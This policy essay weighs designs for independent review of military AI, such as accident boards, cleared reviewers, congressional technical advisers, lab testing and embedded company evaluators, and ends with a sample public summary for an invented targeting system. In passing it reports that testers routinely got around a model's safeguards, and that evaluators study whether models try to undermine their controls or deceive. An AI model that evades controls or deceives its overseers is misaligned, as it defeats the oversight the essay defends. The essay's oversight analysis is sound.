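Suppose the Pentagon invites a statistician to check the model that mistakes 8 of every 100 ordinary trucks for missile launchers. Officials could choose someone who hopes to win Pentagon contracts. They could hand over the test report but not the logs, or suspend the statistician's clearance after a question about a failed strike. They could delete the 8 percent from the published report, or publish it and change nothing. Any proposal for outside review therefore has to answer five questions:

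- Who picks the reviewers, and who can dismiss them?
- What records, people and systems may they demand to see?
- Who controls their clearances?
- Who edits their reports?
- What follows a bad finding?

Clearances are the hardest of these to fix by law, because the *Egan* ruling keeps courts from second-guessing most decisions about them. But members of Congress and federal judges can read classified information without a clearance investigation because of their office. Congress could try to give reviewers access on the same basis for a fixed term, though a president would probably argue that only the executive can decide who gets access. A weaker rule would require the Secretary of Defense to give Congress written reasons before suspending a reviewer's access.

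### An accident board

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. The President nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The board can subpoena records and witnesses. It cannot punish anyone, but the Transportation Department must answer its recommendations within 90 days. Lawyers may not use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which encourages people to talk.

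In January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a passenger jet near Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board does not normally investigate military crashes, but it investigated this one because an airliner was involved. It told the public that the helicopter had been flying above its route's altitude limit and that its altimeters might have misled the crew.

A similar board for military AI could investigate strikes like the one on Minab, but it would need good records. Crash investigators rely on flight recorders, and a targeting system may have no equivalent. In al-Rawi's case, such a board might have found no more than CENTCOM did. It would also examine systems only after something had visibly gone wrong. Fixed terms would not guarantee its independence either, since President Trump dismissed a member of the transportation board in May 2025.

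### A standing reviewer

Britain has an independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, a senior lawyer with a clearance who reads secret files and reports on how the laws work. The Home Secretary appoints the reviewer and must put the annual reports before Parliament. The reviewer has no legal power to demand documents, but the agencies have generally cooperated.

In 2016 David Anderson, then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, reviewed the British spy agencies' powers to collect data in bulk. His small, security-cleared team studied about 60 cases supplied by the agencies. He reported publicly that the agencies had proved a need for three of the four disputed powers. He also recommended a standing panel of technical experts, and such a panel now advises the judge who oversees the agencies' use of surveillance.

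Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor can compel testimony and documents. The government must put the monitor's reports before parliament within 15 sitting days, with the sensitive parts removed.

Both reviewers study laws, so neither routinely examines targeting software. An American version for military AI would need engineers as well as lawyers, but it could still be small and cheap. Its main weakness would be that it depends on one person, whom the government could replace with someone milder when the term ended.

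### Technical advisers for Congress

Congressional committees could hire machine-learning experts and ask the executive branch to grant them clearances. The Senate Intelligence Committee did something similar in the late 1990s, when it set up a group of outside scientists with clearances. The group warned that the National Security Agency was falling behind changes in communications technology.

An adviser of this kind could tell a leader in Senator Rockefeller's position which technical questions to ask. The committee could then demand the answers and cut the program's budget if it did not get them.

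The executive would still decide which advisers could enter special access programs. The public might also learn nothing, because advisers would report to the committee. A committee that wanted to publish the advisers' conclusions would normally ask the agency to check the text for secrets first.

### Testing by government laboratories

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI companies' models, mostly under voluntary agreements. The Energy Department's national laboratories have secure computers and many scientists with clearances. Either could test a military model on classified images its supplier had never seen, and compare several suppliers' models on the same images.

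Reviewers would need to test the software around a model as well as the model itself. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, has said that this software affects how well a model works, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). To test Maven, reviewers would need Palantir's software, the language model inside it, and some officers to operate both.

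Laboratory staff don't answer to the program office, but they answer to the same President. They also have no right to enter a Pentagon program uninvited. The government's safety work with companies can also become secret. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on secret safety measures and on lawmakers who called the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc."

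### Deeks's remedies

Ashley Deeks, who uses the term "double black box" for opaque AI inside secret programs, wants Congress to restrict high-risk uses of AI in national security by law. According to Patel, her proposal also includes a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, prompt notice to Congress of certain AI decisions, and a joint congressional committee on AI. The armed services and intelligence committees now oversee intelligence databases and strikes separately, but a joint committee could follow a target from one to the other. Patel doubts that members and their staff have the expertise to judge what they would receive, so the committee would also need technical advisers.

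Deeks also suggests an expert board, possibly modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Patel calls this kind of oversight "critical," but thinks the existing board would need a much broader mission and more resources to provide it. Members of a new board based on that model would also need better protection against dismissal, since the existing board lost its quorum when President Trump removed three members.

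Deeks wants the military to explain publicly why it uses AI in decisions and perhaps how it tests its data. Patel warns that these explanations could be boilerplate.

### The 2024 memorandum and what remains of it

Agencies could also publish more about their own systems without an outside reviewer. Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence* proposed this while the Biden administration was preparing a national security memorandum on AI. Each agency would keep an inventory describing every system's purpose, training data and risks. Officials would review the inventories, impact assessments and studies of effectiveness to decide what could be declassified. If blacking out secrets made a document unintelligible, the agency would write an unclassified summary. Yearly public reports would include error rates.

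President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 adopted part of this. It required agencies to list their "high-impact" AI systems each year but did not provide for publishing the lists. It also required AI oversight staff to report annually to the heads of their agencies and to release unclassified versions of those reports as far as practicable. In 2025 Patel suggested that agencies, or Congress, publish summaries of the lists.

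President Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026 revoked "certain restrictions" from the Biden years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Constantin (2026), in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*, reports that it also orders an update of the autonomous weapons directive and bars companies from disabling models already in service.

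IANS's *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026) reports that the White House promises systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable," with clear accountability under the chain of command. Accountability to commanders is useful, but it is not outside scrutiny. The 2024 inventories did not have to be public, so outsiders cannot easily tell which agencies compiled them or whether any still do.

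### How the proposals compare

The table assumes that each new body would have the same powers as the one it copies.

| Proposal | Who picks the reviewers? | What may they demand? | Who controls clearances? | Who edits the report? | What follows a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident board | The President, with Senate approval | Records and witnesses, by subpoena | The executive | The board, after agencies remove secrets | Agencies must reply |
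| Standing reviewer | The government | In Britain, what agencies agree to share; in Australia, documents and testimony | The executive | The reviewer, after the government removes secrets | Nothing binding |
| Advisers for Congress | The committee | Whatever the committee can obtain | The executive | The committee, usually after a security check | The committee can seek to cut funding |
| CAISI or national laboratories | Agency heads | What companies and the Pentagon agree to share | The executive | Their own agencies | Nothing binding |
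| Deeks's expert board | The President, with Senate approval | Agency records, including classified ones | The executive | The board, after agencies remove secrets | Nothing binding |
| Inventories and summaries | Nobody; agency staff write them | Nothing | The executive | The agency | Nothing binding |

The executive branch controls clearances under every proposal. Advisers to Congress would have the most power behind them, and a committee with money in its staff budget could hire them without a new law. An accident board would tell the public more about a particular strike, but first Congress would have to create it and the military would have to keep better records.

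### Government tests of frontier models

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models and publishes many of its results. In November 2024, it and its American counterpart, now called CAISI, reported on a version of Claude they had examined before its release. Testers could routinely get around the safeguards they tested. Companies give the institute access voluntarily. The institute studies the same kind of general-purpose models that armed forces use, but it does not appear to have published a test of a military system.

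Testing AI models for nuclear risks comes closer to classified work. Since 2024 the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons has checked whether Claude could help someone build one. Only people who know nuclear secrets can reliably recognize a dangerous answer, so the agency wrote a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff were allowed to read. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that detects dangerous conversations. The company says the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous prompts in an artificial test set and flagged none of the harmless ones.

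The Pentagon could use the same method to tell developers what kinds of error to look for without showing them secret pictures. The nuclear project examines misuse by the public, not how the military uses Claude.

### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, office space, company computers and about the same internal access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish all its safety evidence because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore lets outsiders study the evidence and publish their conclusions, much as a cleared reviewer would.

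Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and it decides what falls into them. METR keeps the right to say how much access it actually received.

Redactions can still remove much of the evidence from a public report. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely but disclosed that Anthropic had cut most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information, which is broader than the set categories it described in October. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

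The evaluators also publicly disagreed with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers cannot check most of the evidence, but they can learn that experts with access have doubts.

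METR's access probably does not cover military use. Anthropic excludes customer data from what it shares with METR, and Anthropic itself could not see the prompts on classified networks even when the Pentagon was a customer.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception.

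Critics told NPR that this fell short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four organizations seemed free to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. The company replied that such work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

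Some of Apollo's terms with OpenAI, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), would suit a military reviewer. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. A similar rule would let a Pentagon reviewer report that officials had declined to confirm an officer's account.

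These assessments cover training and OpenAI's internal use of its models, so they do not reach the Pentagon's classified networks either.

### Objections and replies

Reviewers may come to side with the people they review. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Military reviewers could have even closer ties, because many people with clearances have worked for the armed forces or their suppliers. The technical expert on Anderson's team, for example, had been a senior official at one of the agencies under review.

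Congress could reduce this risk by giving reviewers fixed terms and separate funding, and by barring them for several years from working for any supplier they reviewed. Funding is unsettled even for the companies' evaluators. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluations, although it thinks the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or the government. It aims to publish a proposal on government support for evaluators by December 15, 2026.

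Officials could also use classification to block publication. This would be harder if they had to agree on what a public summary would cover before anyone knew the results. If a result then turned out to be unexpectedly dangerous, they could leave that line blank, but readers would see the gap. The reviewer should also be free to say whether the conclusions depend on anything withheld. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for example, states that, except where noted, nothing withheld was important to its conclusions.

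Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a trusted evaluator's verdict can't replace public evidence, because researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Measurement is less of a problem for false alarms, since statisticians know how to count errors such as misidentified trucks. For harder questions, such as how a model would behave in a war unlike its tests, two teams could study the same secret records separately and publish whether they agreed.

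Cleared experts are scarce, and thorough reviews take time. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, spent two months on the chemical and biological part of one Anthropic risk report, with 110 pages of extra material and more than 70 follow-up questions. Apollo's pilot will take six people four months, or two person-years. At that rate, reviewing each of the Pentagon's 378 reported uses of AI once would take 756 person-years. Reviewing the 20 most dangerous systems every year would take about 40 people, which seems achievable if the government starts clearing reviewers before it needs them.

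Each reviewer is another target for spies. METR (2026) reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Military reviewers could avoid some of this danger by working only on the agency's own computers. Adding forty reviewers to Maven's 100,000 users would also increase the number of targets very little. But a reviewer with access to many programs would know more than a typical user, so agencies would have reason to watch reviewers closely.

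In wartime, a review could take officers away from urgent work. Aviation investigators usually publish basic facts within about a month and finish their analysis later, while similar aircraft keep flying. Reviewers of military AI could likewise work from saved logs while the software stays in use. The Secretary might need the power to postpone a report, but each delay could expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it and gave Congress the reasons. Delay also hurts the military, because commanders cannot learn from a mistake like the one at Minab until they see the evidence.

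### A sample public summary

A summary for an invented system called Gray Heron, which picks out vehicles in drone video, might contain these lines:

- Purpose: Gray Heron recommends vehicles for an analyst to examine. It cannot fire a weapon.
- Access: Four reviewers spent 10 weeks with the program and received every record they requested except one.
- Accuracy: The software met the program's requirement in three of four test conditions. It raised between 5 and 15 false alarms for every 100 ordinary trucks.
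- Updates: The supplier changed the model three times last year. The program retested it once.
- Records: In a random sample of 600 recommendations, 72 had no record of who had reviewed them.
- Harm: One mistaken strike hit a vehicle that the software had recommended.
- Advice: The program should stop using the software in the condition it failed until someone has retested it. The program agreed.
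- Redactions: The Pentagon removed two passages. The finding on accuracy depends partly on one of them.

An enemy would learn that Gray Heron has a weakness, but not whether it involves darkness, fog or a kind of netting. The lines on updates and records would be almost useless to an enemy, but Congress would learn from them that the program is careless. Readers could estimate from the sample that about 9 to 15 percent of all recommendations lack a record of review. The summary leaves out the total number of recommendations because it would show how heavily the military uses the software.

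Officials might have good reason to delay publishing the line on the mistaken strike. If only one unit used Gray Heron, that line could reveal where the unit was operating. The wide range for false alarms could also hide a serious decline, because the true rate could double from 6 to 12 percent and still fall within it. The summary should therefore state whether accuracy has fallen since the last review.
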